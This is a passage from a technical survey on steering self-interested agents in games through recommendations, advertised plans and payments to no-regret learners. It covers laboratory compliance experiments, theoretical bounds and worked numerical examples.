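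Their algorithm keeps this regret, summed over *T* rounds, to the order of *nM* log *T*, where *n* is the number of agents and *M* the number of joint actions. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. With two actions each, *nM* is 8 for two drivers and 10,240 for ten agents. The result holds for agents that always pick their best action, and for less precise agents that may pick any action at least as good as the recommended one. The less precise agents' choices reveal more about their payoffs than perfect best responses do, and let the coordinator learn those payoffs up to changes that don't affect behaviour.

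The guarantee covers obedience, not welfare. For example, a coordinator that always told A to go and B to yield would have zero regret. The model also assumes that agents consider only the current round, so it leaves out drivers who disobey now hoping for better advice later.

### How often people follow recommendations

Laboratory experiments with people mostly use Chicken and similar games. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used a version that pays each player 39 if both yield and 3 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 9 and the other gets 48. Their private recommendations would pay each player 31.1 on average, compared with 28.5 from a public coin flip. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well above the equilibrium in which players randomize, though less than the scheme's predicted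 payoff.

People may have disobeyed partly because the scheme gave them no positive reason to yield. For a player advised to yield, both actions were worth exactly 21 if the other player obeyed, so a little doubt about the other player could change the decision. Cason and Sharma tested the effect of doubt by pairing people with computer programs that always obeyed, and people then played the recommended equilibrium. They still did so when other people received the programs' earnings, which suggests that the earlier disobedience came from doubt about whether the partner would obey and not from feelings about the partner's payoff.

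Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow advice because it is an equilibrium, because it pays more, or just because an experimenter offers it. Their 192 participants played 40 rounds of Chicken with changing partners, 20 with recommendations and 20 without. Each player got 7 if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Participants knew the probabilities of the recommendations and that they were free to disobey. Each group saw one of four recommendation schemes, including a "very good" one that is not a correlated equilibrium.

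| Scheme | Both yield / one yields / both go | Payoff each if all obey | Recommendations followed | Expected match if ignored | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33% / 67% / 0% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash (coin flip) | 0% / 100% / 0% | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0% / 80% / 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 80% / 20% / 0% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The fifth column is the share of choices that would match the recommendations by chance if people played the random equilibrium. Compliance was clearly higher than this only under the good and coin-flip schemes. Under the very good scheme, if the other player obeys, a player told to "yield" can average 8 by going and about 6.6 by yielding. People seem to have learned this, because compliance with "yield" fell from about 75% to just over 50% during the 20 rounds. The bad scheme satisfies the obedience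 constraints, but people mostly ignored its recommendations and earned more than they would have by obeying.

Without recommendations, people's average payoff was 5.39. The good scheme would have raised it by nearly a full point if both players had always obeyed, but it raised it by only 0.06, and the differences in payoffs between the four schemes were not statistically significant. The recommended outcome is assured only when both players obey, which happened 53% of the time under the good scheme. That scheme never recommends a crash, but crashes still occurred in 14% of rounds, compared with 16% without recommendations. Individuals who followed more of the good or coin-flip recommendations earned more, and people were somewhat more likely to follow advice if doing so had worked for them before.

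#### When the advice favours someone else

Even advice that satisfies the constraints can leave one player with much less than the other. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) tested whether this inequity reduces compliance. Their 288 participants played two-player games in which players earn something only if they choose different actions, and one action then pays more than the other. A fair random draw decided which player the computer's recommendations would favour. These are the compliance rates when everyone received recommendations.

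| Payoffs (favoured, unfavoured) | Favoured player follows | Unfavoured player follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 92% | 84% |
| 13, 7 | 87% | 79% |
| 10, 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 7, 1 | 91% | 58% |
| 10, 1 | 87% | 47% |
| 13, 1 | 92% | 41% |

An unfavoured player who expects the other to obey gives up money by disobeying, since both then get nothing. Anbarcı and colleagues explain this choice by a dislike of earning less than the other player. If a player subtracts α times the gap from its own payoff, the lower payment *n* is worth accepting only when *n* − α(*M* − *n*) is at least zero, where *M* is the higher payment. With payoffs of 10 and 7, this holds for any α up to 7/3, but with 13 and 1 it fails once α exceeds 1/12. A coordinator that checks the obedience constraints using only monetary payoffs can therefore misjudge who will obey. Giving both players an equal chance of being favoured didn't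 remove the problem, even though each could expect to benefit over many rounds.

In another part of the experiment, one player in each pair chose whether both received advice. These players asked for it 78% of the time, with no systematic difference between the games. Unfavoured players followed the advice more often than when it was automatic, but this part always came last, so experience could explain the change.

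#### The form of the advice

Other experiments that Forges and Ray review suggest that presentation matters. Duffy, Lai and Lim found that more people coordinated using a public signal when it named the actions than when it used a code, especially when partners kept changing. Bone and colleagues designed a version of Chicken in which obeying "go" and obeying "yield" were equally rewarding, but people still followed "yield" 75% of the time and "go" 65%.

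People were much less willing to commit in advance. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta offered pairs a coarse scheme that would have paid both players more than the Nash equilibrium, and fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it. About 70% of participants accepted a lottery with the same odds and payoffs when they chose alone, so dislike of the gamble doesn't explain most of the refusals.

### Language-model agents

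Recent work with language models is only indirectly relevant to recommendations. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where each agent's self-interest works against the group. In the single-round versions, all the models consistently chose the selfish action. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, so any scheme that ever recommends cooperation violates the obedience constraint, and advice alone should not change the behaviour of an agent that maximizes its own payoff. The study tested arrangements that change the game. Of these, contracts and mediators to which agents can delegate their choice produced the most cooperation.

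Recommendations look more promising in games like Chicken, where agents need to take different actions and each has some reason to accept its role. In *CoopEval*, most of the models' explanations were based at least partly on self-interest and strategic equilibrium. A model that reasons this way might be more reliable than people at following recommendations that satisfy the obedience constraint, but only if it expects the other agents to obey.

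## Advertised plans that only some agents follow

The obedience constraint covers only the case in which everyone else obeys, and people in the experiments often didn't. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009) assume that many agents won't obey. They ask whether a coordinator can move a group from a bad equilibrium to a good one by announcing a plan that only some agents follow, and only for a while. One of their examples is a road sign that suggests a different route to a bridge. Some drivers follow the sign, while others ignore it or choose a route based on where the first group went.

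How many agents must follow an advertised plan for it to work depends on the game. In some games one follower can be enough, but others need more than half the agents to follow, and in one game the plan can fail even if all but two follow it.

### The advertising model

The agents may start anywhere, including in a bad equilibrium. The model then has four steps.

1. The coordinator broadcasts a plan that names an action for every agent.
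2. Each agent independently adopts its part of the plan with probability α. These followers keep to the advertised action for now.
3. The other agents settle into an equilibrium among themselves, treating the followers' actions as fixed. If several equilibria are possible, the analysis assumes the worst one.
4. The followers stop following. All agents then take turns switching to their best responses until they reach a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

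Balcan and colleagues consider only games in which the last step always ends. The broadcast doesn't change any payoffs, and the final outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so no agent has to keep sacrificing to sustain it. For the same reason, the broadcast can't help where the only equilibrium is bad, as in the game of the two drivers who both take the short road.

### A star with 101 agents

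*Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2011) applies the model to covering games, in which each agent is either on or off. An agent that is on loses a fixed amount, and an agent that is off is penalized for every group it belongs to in which nobody is on. For example, the agents could be battery-powered sensors, with each area needing at least one sensor awake.

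One of their examples is a star network, in which a central agent is linked to every other agent and the others, the leaves, are not linked to each other. Suppose there are 100 leaves. An agent that is on pays 0.5, and an agent that is off pays 1 for each neighbour that is also off. In the bad equilibrium, all the leaves are on and the centre is off, for a total cost of 50. This is an equilibrium because a leaf that switched off would pay 1 instead of 0.5, and the centre already pays nothing. In the best outcome, only the centre is on, and the total cost is 0.5. This is also an equilibrium, because the centre would pay 100 if it switched off.

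The coordinator advertises the best outcome. Suppose only one leaf follows and switches off. Both ends of its link to the centre are now off, so the centre faces a penalty of 1 and does better to switch on for 0.5. The other leaves then have no reason to stay on. If the centre is the only follower, the leaves switch off in response. In both cases, a single follower moves the whole group to the advertised outcome, and no agent gains by switching back at the end.

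The broadcast therefore fails only if nobody follows. At α = 0.05, this happens with probability 0.95^101, or about 0.6%. If the centre always ignored the advice, this figure would barely change, because at least one of the 100 leaves would still very probably follow. The size of the group matters much more. In a star with ten leaves, the broadcast would fail 57% of the time at the same α.

The costs to each agent show who gains from the change.

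| | Bad equilibrium | One leaf follows, centre has not reacted | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf that follows | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each other leaf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 50 | 51.5 | 0.5 |

Each leaf ends up saving 0.5 per round, while the centre's cost rises from 0 to 0.5. Switching on benefits the centre only because a leaf has already made the centre's old position worse. The leaves could cover the centre's cost by contributing 0.005 each, but the model doesn't include transfers.

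The first leaf to follow the plan also loses 1 per round until the centre reacts. If it switched back on before then, the group would remain in the bad equilibrium. One follower is enough only because of the model's assumption that followers keep following the plan while the others adjust.

### Other covering games

The star is a vertex cover game, in which every link needs at least one of its ends to be on. For these games, Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues prove that the final cost is at most a constant multiple of the advertised plan's cost, no matter how bad the starting equilibrium is. They assume that the costs of being on and the penalties all lie between two fixed positive numbers.

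The guarantee is weaker for set cover games, where the groups can have more than two members. If group size is capped, the final cost may be on the order of the square of the advertised plan's cost, times a factor that depends on how the groups overlap. Ignoring that factor and constants, a plan that costs 10 could lead to an equilibrium that costs 100.

A carefully designed plan avoids the square. *Near-Optimality in Covering Games by Exposing Global Information* (2014), a later version of the work, gives an efficient way to build a plan whose cost is on the order of log *n* times the optimum for *n* agents. The group then quickly reaches an equilibrium with a cost of the same order. A plan with the right structure can therefore have a better guarantee than a slightly lower-cost plan without it. This helps a coordinator that can't find the lowest-cost plan, since finding it is computationally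 hard in these games.

### Sharing the cost of a bus

In fair cost-sharing games, agents choose routes through a network and split the cost of each link equally with everyone else who uses it. With *n* agents, the worst equilibrium can cost *n* times as much as the optimum, but there is always an equilibrium that costs at most about log *n* times as much.

Suppose 100 commuters can each drive for a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 10 in total. If everyone drives, the total cost is 100, and a commuter who switched to the bus alone would pay the full 10. Once ten commuters are on the bus, an eleventh would pay only 10/11, so the rest start to join. If each commuter follows an advertisement for the bus with probability α = 0.2, about 20 follow it, and the campaign almost always succeeds. At α = 0.05, usually about five follow it, pay 2 each, attract nobody else and go back to their cars.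 The campaign gets at least ten followers only about 3% of the time.

Balcan and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the expected final cost is at most on the order of (log *n*)/α times the optimum. The proof has two parts.

- **While the followers hold out.** Take a link that costs *c* and has *m* users in the advertised plan. About α*m* of them follow. A non-follower can always switch to its advertised route, where its share of this link averages at most *c*/(α*m*). Adding up these shares gives a total on the order of 1/α times the cost of the plan.
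- **After they stop.** These games have a potential function, a single number that falls whenever an agent lowers its own cost by switching. It is never less than the total cost and never more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times that cost. Since the potential can only fall from here, the total cost can grow by at most this factor, which is roughly log *n*.

The theorem holds for any α above zero, but its bound is weak when α and the group are both small. For the 100 commuters at α = 0.05, the bound is far above the 100 they already pay. With 1,000 commuters and the same bus, 5% would provide about 50 followers, which is more than enough.

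Agents that learn without the broadcast may not fill the bus. *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) studies a version in which each commuter can also choose from many private cars. It considers a broad class of learners that take turns and never favour an action that has always been worse than another. Until enough people happen to ride the bus at once, it looks worse than every car, so each learner tries it very rarely. The expected time to fill it grows faster than any polynomial in the number of commuters. The broadcast helps by getting agents to try the same alternative at the same time.

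### When half the agents must follow

Party affiliation games have a much higher threshold. Each agent picks one of two colours and has positive links to some agents and negative links to others. It receives a penalty of 1 for each positive link to an agent of the other colour and 1 for each negative link to an agent of its own colour. If all links are positive, this is a consensus game, as when two countries choose between metric and imperial units.

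Suppose one tightly connected half of the group is red and the other half is blue, with a few links between them. The coordinator advertises red to everyone, and 40% follow. A blue agent that didn't follow still sees mostly blue neighbours, so it stays blue. When the campaign ends, the followers in the blue half switch back. With 60% following, most agents in the blue half would see a red majority and switch to red permanently.

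Balcan and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp if every agent has enough neighbours. For any fixed α above 1/2, a consensus game reaches the optimum with high probability, and other party affiliation games come within a constant factor of it. When α is below 1/2, the final cost in some networks is on the order of *n*² times the optimum, whatever plan is advertised.

In consensus games, the proof requires each agent to have at least ln(*n*)/(α − 1/2)² neighbours, which is about 690 for 1,000 agents at α = 0.6. With that many neighbours, it is very unlikely that any agent has too few followers among them. Choosing which agents follow the plan can reduce the number of followers needed. If every agent in a consensus game has an odd number of neighbours, there is always a set of at most half the agents that is enough.

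In a job-scheduling game, the group may miss the best equilibrium even if nearly every job follows the plan. Suppose there are 100 jobs and 100 machines, and each job takes almost no time on its own machine and one hour on any other. If 98 jobs follow the plan, the remaining two can end up on each other's machines. Neither gains by moving to its own machine, because it would have to share that machine with the other job, which takes an hour there. The result is an hour's delay that the best equilibrium avoids. This can happen even if the coordinator chooses which 98 jobs follow the plan.

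### Why an agent would follow

The main objection to the advertising model concerns the followers' motives. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model assumes followers obey even when doing so may be against their interest, and that it guarantees only an approximately optimal outcome. (Their own steering method assumes only no-regret learning, but it pays the agents.)

In the star, a leaf that expects the centre to follow with probability 0.05 would at first lose 0.95 on average by switching off, compared with 0.5 by staying on. The advertised plan is an equilibrium, but that gives the leaf a reason to follow it only if it thinks the centre is likely to be on. A patient leaf might accept the early loss because it expects to lose nothing later, but it would still prefer another leaf to switch off first.

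The learn-then-decide model, from the 2013 paper by Balcan and colleagues, partly addresses this by letting each agent choose whether to follow the plan, instead of dividing the agents into followers and non-followers. Agents move one at a time in random order. On its turn, an agent plays its advertised action with probability at least α and its best response otherwise. After a fixed period of exploration, each agent uses its experience to commit permanently to either the advertised action or best responding.

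The guarantees hold whichever rule each agent chooses, even if every agent rejects the advice. By the time the agents decide, the group has probably reached a low-cost state, and best responses from there can't raise the cost much. In cost-sharing games, the final expected cost is on the order of log *n* × log(*nm*) times the optimum, where *m* is now the number of links in the whole network. For vertex cover games, Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues again show that the final cost is within a constant factor of the advertised cost.

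Repeated trials can also succeed where a single round of advertising fails. In the star with ten leaves, a long exploration period gives each agent many chances to try the advice, which makes success very likely. It does the same in a consensus game made up of separate four-agent rings, each ring having two adjacent red agents and two adjacent blue ones. In the advertising model at α = 0.6, about 2.6% of these rings have no followers and may never change. Under learn-then-decide, Balcan and colleagues prove that consensus games on any network reach the optimum with high probability if α is above 1/2, however few neighbours each agent has. On lines and grids, any α above zero is enough given more time, because a small cluster of agents that adopts the advertised colour has no reason to switch back.

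However, the agents have to keep trying the advice throughout the exploration period, even if following it has left them worse off every time. In consensus games on general networks, they have to follow it more than half the time, which is a lot of experimentation for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. A second version of the model lets agents adjust their probabilities as they go, but only slowly. Its guarantee for cost-sharing games also requires many agents with the same start and destination.

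Whether agents learn to trust the advice depends on when they measure its effects. A best response minimises an agent's cost immediately after it moves, so an agent that looks only at that cost will never find the advice better. In the star, a leaf's cost rises from 0.5 to 1 when it switches off. If the leaf instead adds up its costs until its next turn, following the advice can look better, because the centre may have switched on by then.

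Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, study a coordinator that doesn't need agents to follow its recommendations. Their agents are Q-learners choosing routes through a road network where self-interested drivers all crowd onto a shortcut, which makes the average trip a third longer than it could be. Each learner keeps a separate estimate of each route's value for each recommendation it might receive. The coordinator can work out how a learner would respond to any recommendation, so it sends one that leads the learner to take the route it wants, even if the recommendation names a different route.

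In simulations, this moved even large groups towards the social optimum, which is not an equilibrium of the game. A larger set of possible messages gave the coordinator more influence. But this coordinator needs to know far more about the agents than one that broadcasts a plan, and it relies on the agents not settling on their best responses. Carissimo and colleagues conjecture that recommendations alone can't steer no-regret learners, although payments can.

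## Payments that steer learning agents to a chosen equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues show that a coordinator can use payments to lead no-regret learners to a Nash equilibrium of its choice, while its average payment per round shrinks towards zero. The agents only need to have low regret when payments count as part of their payoffs. But the coordinator has to know the game, and its total spending has to grow with the number of rounds.

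### The steering problem

Zhang and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The coordinator picks a target equilibrium and knows an upper limit $R(T)$ on each agent's regret, which is summed over $T$ rounds here rather than averaged. Each round has three steps.

1. The coordinator sets a payment for each agent that depends on what everyone does. Payments can't be negative, and there is a cap on how large they can be.
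2. The agents choose their strategies.
3. Each agent receives its payoff plus its payment.

The agents don't need to know the payment rule, because they can learn from what they receive.

The coordinator aims for both the average payment to each agent and the group's distance from the target to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. This distance is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between the share of rounds that ended in that outcome and the outcome's share under the target. If the target is a single joint action, the distance is twice the share of rounds in which the group did something else, so a distance of 0.1 means that the group was off target in 5% of rounds.

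Without the first aim, the problem would be trivial, since a coordinator with unlimited money could buy any outcome. The aim concerns only the payments that agents collect, so the coordinator can make large offers if agents rarely qualify for them.

### A bonus and a guarantee

The payment rule builds on k-implementation, which Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. A coordinator offers payments that make a chosen action the best one for every agent, whatever the others do, and *k* is the amount it ends up paying. They found that *k* can be zero only if the target is a Nash equilibrium. In that case, the coordinator promises each agent enough to make following the target worthwhile even if others don't, and it owes nothing if everyone follows.

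This leaves one gap. The guarantee makes following at least as good as any other action, but an agent may be indifferent, and a no-regret learner that is indifferent might do anything. Zhang and colleagues close the gap with a small bonus, α. If $d_i$ is agent *i*'s part of the target, its payment is:

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ departs from } d_i \\ \alpha & \text{if every agent follows the target} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ follows but another agent departs} \end{cases}$$

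If all the other agents follow, $d_i$ is already a best response for agent *i* because the target is a Nash equilibrium, and the bonus adds at least α to its advantage. If another agent deviates, the guarantee pays 1 to agent *i* for following, which is the most any action could earn in the game itself, and the bonus again adds α. Following is therefore better than every other action by at least α in every round.

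Each departure then adds at least α to the agent's regret relative to always following, so an agent with low total regret can't have departed often. Let $\varepsilon = 4nR(T)/T$ for *n* agents, where the factor of 4 allows for the wider range of payoffs once payments are included. The share of rounds in which each agent departs, summed over all agents, is at most ε/α.

- The distance from the target is at most 2ε/α.
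- The average payment to each agent is at most α + ε/α. The first term is the bonus, and the second covers the rounds in which the agent claims on the guarantee.

A larger bonus reduces departures but costs more in the rounds when everyone follows. Setting α to √ε balances these effects and makes both bounds at most 2√ε.

For two agents whose regret is at most √*T*, ε is 8/√*T*. The bounds work out as follows.

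| Rounds | Bonus α | Bound on average payment and distance | Share of rounds on target, at least | Bound on total payment per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 72% | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 0.18 | 91% | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 97% | 5.7 million |

The bounds shrink in proportion to *T*^−1/4, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. They are upper limits for the least cooperative learners the assumption allows, and typical learners may do much better.

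### The stag hunt with payments

In the stag hunt from the first section, payoffs run from −10 to 4, a range of 14, so one unit in the scaled version is worth 14 in the original game. With a million rounds to play, the coordinator offers each hunter a bonus of about 1.25 for hunting stag, plus 14 if the other hunter doesn't hunt stag. These are the hunters' payoffs with payments included.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
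|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 5.25, 5.25 | 5.25, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 5.25 | 1, 1 |

A hunter that chooses stag now gets 5.25 whatever its partner does. Without payments, it had to be more than 11/12 sure that its partner would also choose stag for stag to be worthwhile, but it no longer needs that confidence. If A switches to stag first, it receives the guaranteed payment until B also switches, which B has reason to do because it gets only 3 from hare.

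The general bound is fairly weak for this game, where the best equilibrium pays 4. It allows an average payment of 2.5 per hunter per round after a million rounds, and 0.8 even after 100 million.

The stag hunt doesn't need the bonus. With the guarantee alone, stag always pays 4 and hare pays 3 or 1, so stag is already better by at least 1. The same argument then limits each hunter's average payment to 0.39 after a million rounds and 0.04 after 100 million, and limits the distance to 0.11 and 0.01. These bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, much faster than with the bonus. The bonus is for targets that leave some agent indifferent, which a coordinator can check if it knows the payoffs.

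### Why a fixed budget fails

The total payment keeps growing even though the average payment approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every set of no-regret learners in every game.

Suppose two agents have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the coordinator can spend 100 in total. The agents can play the bad joint action without regret as long as it remains an equilibrium. To stop it from being an equilibrium in some round, the coordinator has to make an offer from which the agents can collect more than 0.5, and they can do so at most 200 times before the money runs out. The agents in the proof also play any equilibrium they like in the first 10,000 rounds. They could therefore play the bad equilibrium in all but 10,200 rounds, even if the game lasts for billions, and still satisfy the no-regret condition.

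These agents were constructed to be unhelpful. Real learners that reach the good equilibrium would probably stay there after the payments stopped, since neither gains by being the only one to leave. But the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee this, so a coordinator that relies only on that assumption has to keep some money available.

### Targets that need advice

The payment rule requires a target equilibrium in which each agent plays a single action. Payments alone can't always lead learners to equilibria in which agents randomise.

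Zhang and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Each gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. A third party makes no choice but loses 10 whenever they match. Among the equilibria, social welfare is highest when both agents choose at random, because they match only half the time. But two agents who always choose A also have no regret. To make a mismatch stable, the coordinator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round, so either the agents match too often or the payments never vanish.

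The coordinator can solve this with advice, by flipping a separate coin for each agent and privately recommending A or B. An agent told to play A knows that the other agent was equally likely to be told A or B. If the other agent obeys, the first is therefore indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and the small bonus makes obeying the better choice. In effect, following the recommendation becomes a definite action in a larger game, and the payment rule works as before.

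A coordinator that can both pay and advise learners can steer them to any correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, it could reach the scheme that averages 5.25 for each driver, in which a driver told to yield expects the same payoff whether or not it obeys. Payments also help with the distrust that seemed to cause much of the disobedience in the laboratory experiments, because the coordinator compensates a driver who obeys when the other doesn't.

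This version requires more than low regret against single actions. The agents must have low regret compared with every fixed way of responding to the recommendations, including rules such as "obey when told to go, but also go when told to yield".

### When the coordinator sees only what happened

In a one-shot game, where all agents choose once and simultaneously, the coordinator sees everything it needs by watching them play. In a sequential game such as poker, an agent's strategy also covers situations that never came up in play. A coordinator that can see full strategies, for example because the agents are programs it can inspect, can adjust its payments so that each agent has the same incentives as if everyone else had followed the target. The bounds then shrink at the same rate as in one-shot games.

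Usually the coordinator sees only the moves the agents made. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case, for any fixed cap on the payment per round, steering fails in some games. Their example is a stag hunt for *n* hunters who don't know which of two situations they are in.

- **Alone.** One hunter chooses by itself. Hare pays it 0.5, and stag pays nothing.
- **Together.** The hunters choose one after another, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each gets 1. The hunt ends with nothing for anyone as soon as one chooses hare.

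Each hunter is alone with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the joint hunt has the same probability. If everyone hunts stag, each hunter averages twice what it would get from hare. But a single hunter gains nothing by switching to stag when all the others hunt hare.

The coordinator could pay hunters for choosing stag when alone, but it would keep paying them after everyone had switched, so the average payment wouldn't vanish. It could instead pay a hunter who goes first in the joint hunt and chooses stag, if the next hunter chooses hare. These payments would stop once everyone hunts stag. However, each hunter goes first in the joint hunt with a probability of only 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so the payment has to be more than *n*/2 to make stag more attractive than hare. With 100 hunters, that is over 50, in a game where nobody can earn more than 1. Any fixed cap on payments is therefore too low for a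 large enough group.

Steering becomes possible again if the cap on payments can rise with the number of rounds, *T*. The coordinator pays everyone a small bonus when all have followed the target, and a large amount to those who followed it when someone else didn't. The bound on the average payment shrinks in proportion to *T*^−1/8, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. For a game with 100 possible endings and regret of at most √*T*, the bound stays above 1 until about 1.7 quadrillion rounds have passed, which makes it almost useless as a practical forecast.

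### Steering in four benchmark games

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give a more encouraging picture. They tested the method for realised play in four sequential games:

- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler can offer bribes to an inspector
- a small general-sum version of Battleship
- a ridesharing game, in which two drivers race to pick up passengers and neither earns anything if they arrive at the same time

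The agents learned with CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for such games. The coordinator calculated the best equilibrium in advance and made no payments in the first ten rounds. The payment settings from the theory were too extreme to be useful, so the researchers fixed the large payment at a modest level and adjusted the bonus according to how far the agents were from the target.

The agents moved to the best equilibrium in all four games, for several types of correlated equilibrium. In most cases, a large payment of at most 8 brought them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Higher payments sped this up but cost more. All these runs used one learning algorithm, so they don't show how the method would perform with the difficult learners in the impossibility proofs.

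### Targets outside equilibrium

Steering agents to the target can cost the coordinator nothing in the long run only because no agent gains by leaving the target once everyone is there. If the target is not an equilibrium, at least one agent gains by leaving, and the coordinator has to pay more than that gain in every round to keep the agent there.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies how payments can steer learning agents in an investment game. Two agents each decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The coordinator wants both to invest in every round, and it can make payments and send public signals about the conditions.

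Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. An agent that invests alone gets 0.2, and one that doesn't invest gets nothing. If both invest, each gets 0.3 in good conditions and −0.6 in bad ones, an average of −0.15, so either would do better by staying out while the other invests. To keep both investing, the coordinator has to pay each agent at least 0.15 per round on average, or 150,000 over a million rounds. Promising to compensate an agent if the other stops investing doesn't help, because the loss occurs when both invest. Signals can change when an agent expects to lose, but an agent that always invests still loses 0.15 per round on average.

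Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, neither information alone nor information with vanishing payments is enough to steer the agents to the target. They use a constant payment that makes investing worthwhile even in bad conditions, which takes more than 0.6 per round in this example. The share of rounds off target then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*. They also add a round of signalling before the game so the agents start closer to the target. In simulations averaged over 50 runs, this brought the agents to the target sooner, but in theory it improves the bound only by a constant factor.

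Whether a permanent payment is worthwhile depends on what the coordinator gets in return. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator tries to maximise its own payoff minus its payments. It would pay to keep both agents investing if that outcome were worth at least 0.3 per round more to it than the best outcome it could get without paying. The paper's algorithm comes within an amount of order *T*^−1/4 of the best average result possible against no-regret learners.

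### Learning the payoffs while steering

The results so far assume that the coordinator knows every agent's payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed the first algorithm that steers arbitrary no-regret learners without that knowledge.

To learn what a no-regret agent wants, Zhang, Chen and colleagues have the coordinator choose payments that keep the agent's total reward as low as possible while the agent tries to raise it. The payments settle where they exactly cancel the differences in value between the agent's actions. If one action is worth 0.3 more than another, the coordinator ends up paying 0.3 more for the worse one, so the average payments reveal the agent's preferences. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent takes it fails because no-regret learners remember earlier payments. An agent that did very well in the past can behave in almost any way for a long time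 without building up regret, so its choices don't reveal its preferences.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to the obvious method and use signals to deal with the memory problem. They give each test a new label and assume that the agents learn separately under each label, so the agents start every test afresh. Suppose the coordinator wants to know how much more A values hare than stag when B hunts hare, and the true answer is 11.

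1. It pays B enough to keep B hunting hare almost all the time.
2. It knows only that the answer lies between 0 and 14, so it offers A 3.5 for hunting stag in one test and 10.5 in another.
3. It counts how often A hunts stag in each test. If A does so at least three quarters of the time, the offer was about enough or more. If A does so at most a quarter of the time, the offer was about enough or less. Anything in between is inconclusive.
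4. It narrows the range and repeats the process with two new offers.

When offered 3.5, A keeps hunting hare, which rules out most of the range below 3.5. An offer of 10.5 is so close to 11 that the result may be inconclusive. The coordinator therefore tests two offers at a time, far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear answer.

Keeping B in place during learning costs twice the game's range of payoffs each round, or 28 in this example. Even if the agents' regret is no more than √*T*, each of the first two tests takes more than 9,000 rounds. The full algorithm therefore uses only about *T*^(3/4) rounds for learning, which is 1% of the total when *T* is 100 million. In the other rounds, it recommends actions, pays agents for following them, and improves its recommendations as its estimates get better.

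This answers Zhang and colleagues' open question of whether a coordinator that sees only realised play in a sequential game can find the best equilibrium and steer agents to it at the same time. The table compares the rates without constants and logarithmic factors. The last row is Yorulmaz and Başar's result, and the others come from the March 2026 version of the steering paper. That version's introduction gives *T*^−1/8 for both quantities in the second row, but its theorem proves the faster rate for distance.

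| Setting | What the coordinator knows at the start | Average payment | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, or full strategies visible | Payoffs and target | *T*^−1/4 | *T*^−1/4 |
| Sequential game, only realised play visible | Payoffs and target | *T*^−1/8 | *T*^−1/4 |
| Full strategies visible, target found during play | Payoffs and its own objective | *T*^−1/6 | *T*^−1/6 |
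| Sequential game, only realised play visible, target found during play | Rules and its own objective | *T*^−1/8 | *T*^−1/4 |

The rates in the last row match those in the second, although the coordinator starts out knowing less. The algorithm achieves this only under the stronger assumption that agents keep a separate memory for each label and have low regret within each one. Yorulmaz and Başar suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. They also target a narrower type of correlated equilibrium.

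The experiments tested the algorithm on two-player Kuhn poker and a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, players get 1 each if they both hunt stag and 0.6 each if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 0.7. In 20 runs of the stag hunt, the hunters learned to obey almost immediately, but the recommendations started out close to random and took tens of thousands of rounds to become good. Hunters who obey random recommendations average 0.575 before payments, slightly less than the 0.6 they would get by both hunting hare, so early on obedience is worthwhile because of the bonus.

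A coordinator also can't learn from behaviour alone which equilibrium is best for the agents. An agent's behaviour shows how it compares its own actions, but not any part of its payoff that depends only on what others do. In the original stag hunt, suppose each hunter received an extra 6 whenever its partner hunted hare. Neither hunter's choice would change, because its own action wouldn't affect whether it received the extra 6. But each hunter would now get 7 if both hunted hare, and still get 4 if both hunted stag. A coordinator that had learned the game only from behaviour couldn't tell the two versions apart, and might steer the hunters to the worse equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Başar avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinator already knows its own objective, which in their stag hunt was the hunters' average payoff.

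### Assuming a particular learning rule

The bounds are so loose partly because the no-regret assumption covers a very wide range of learners, including agents that work together against the coordinator. Other methods assume more about how the agents learn.

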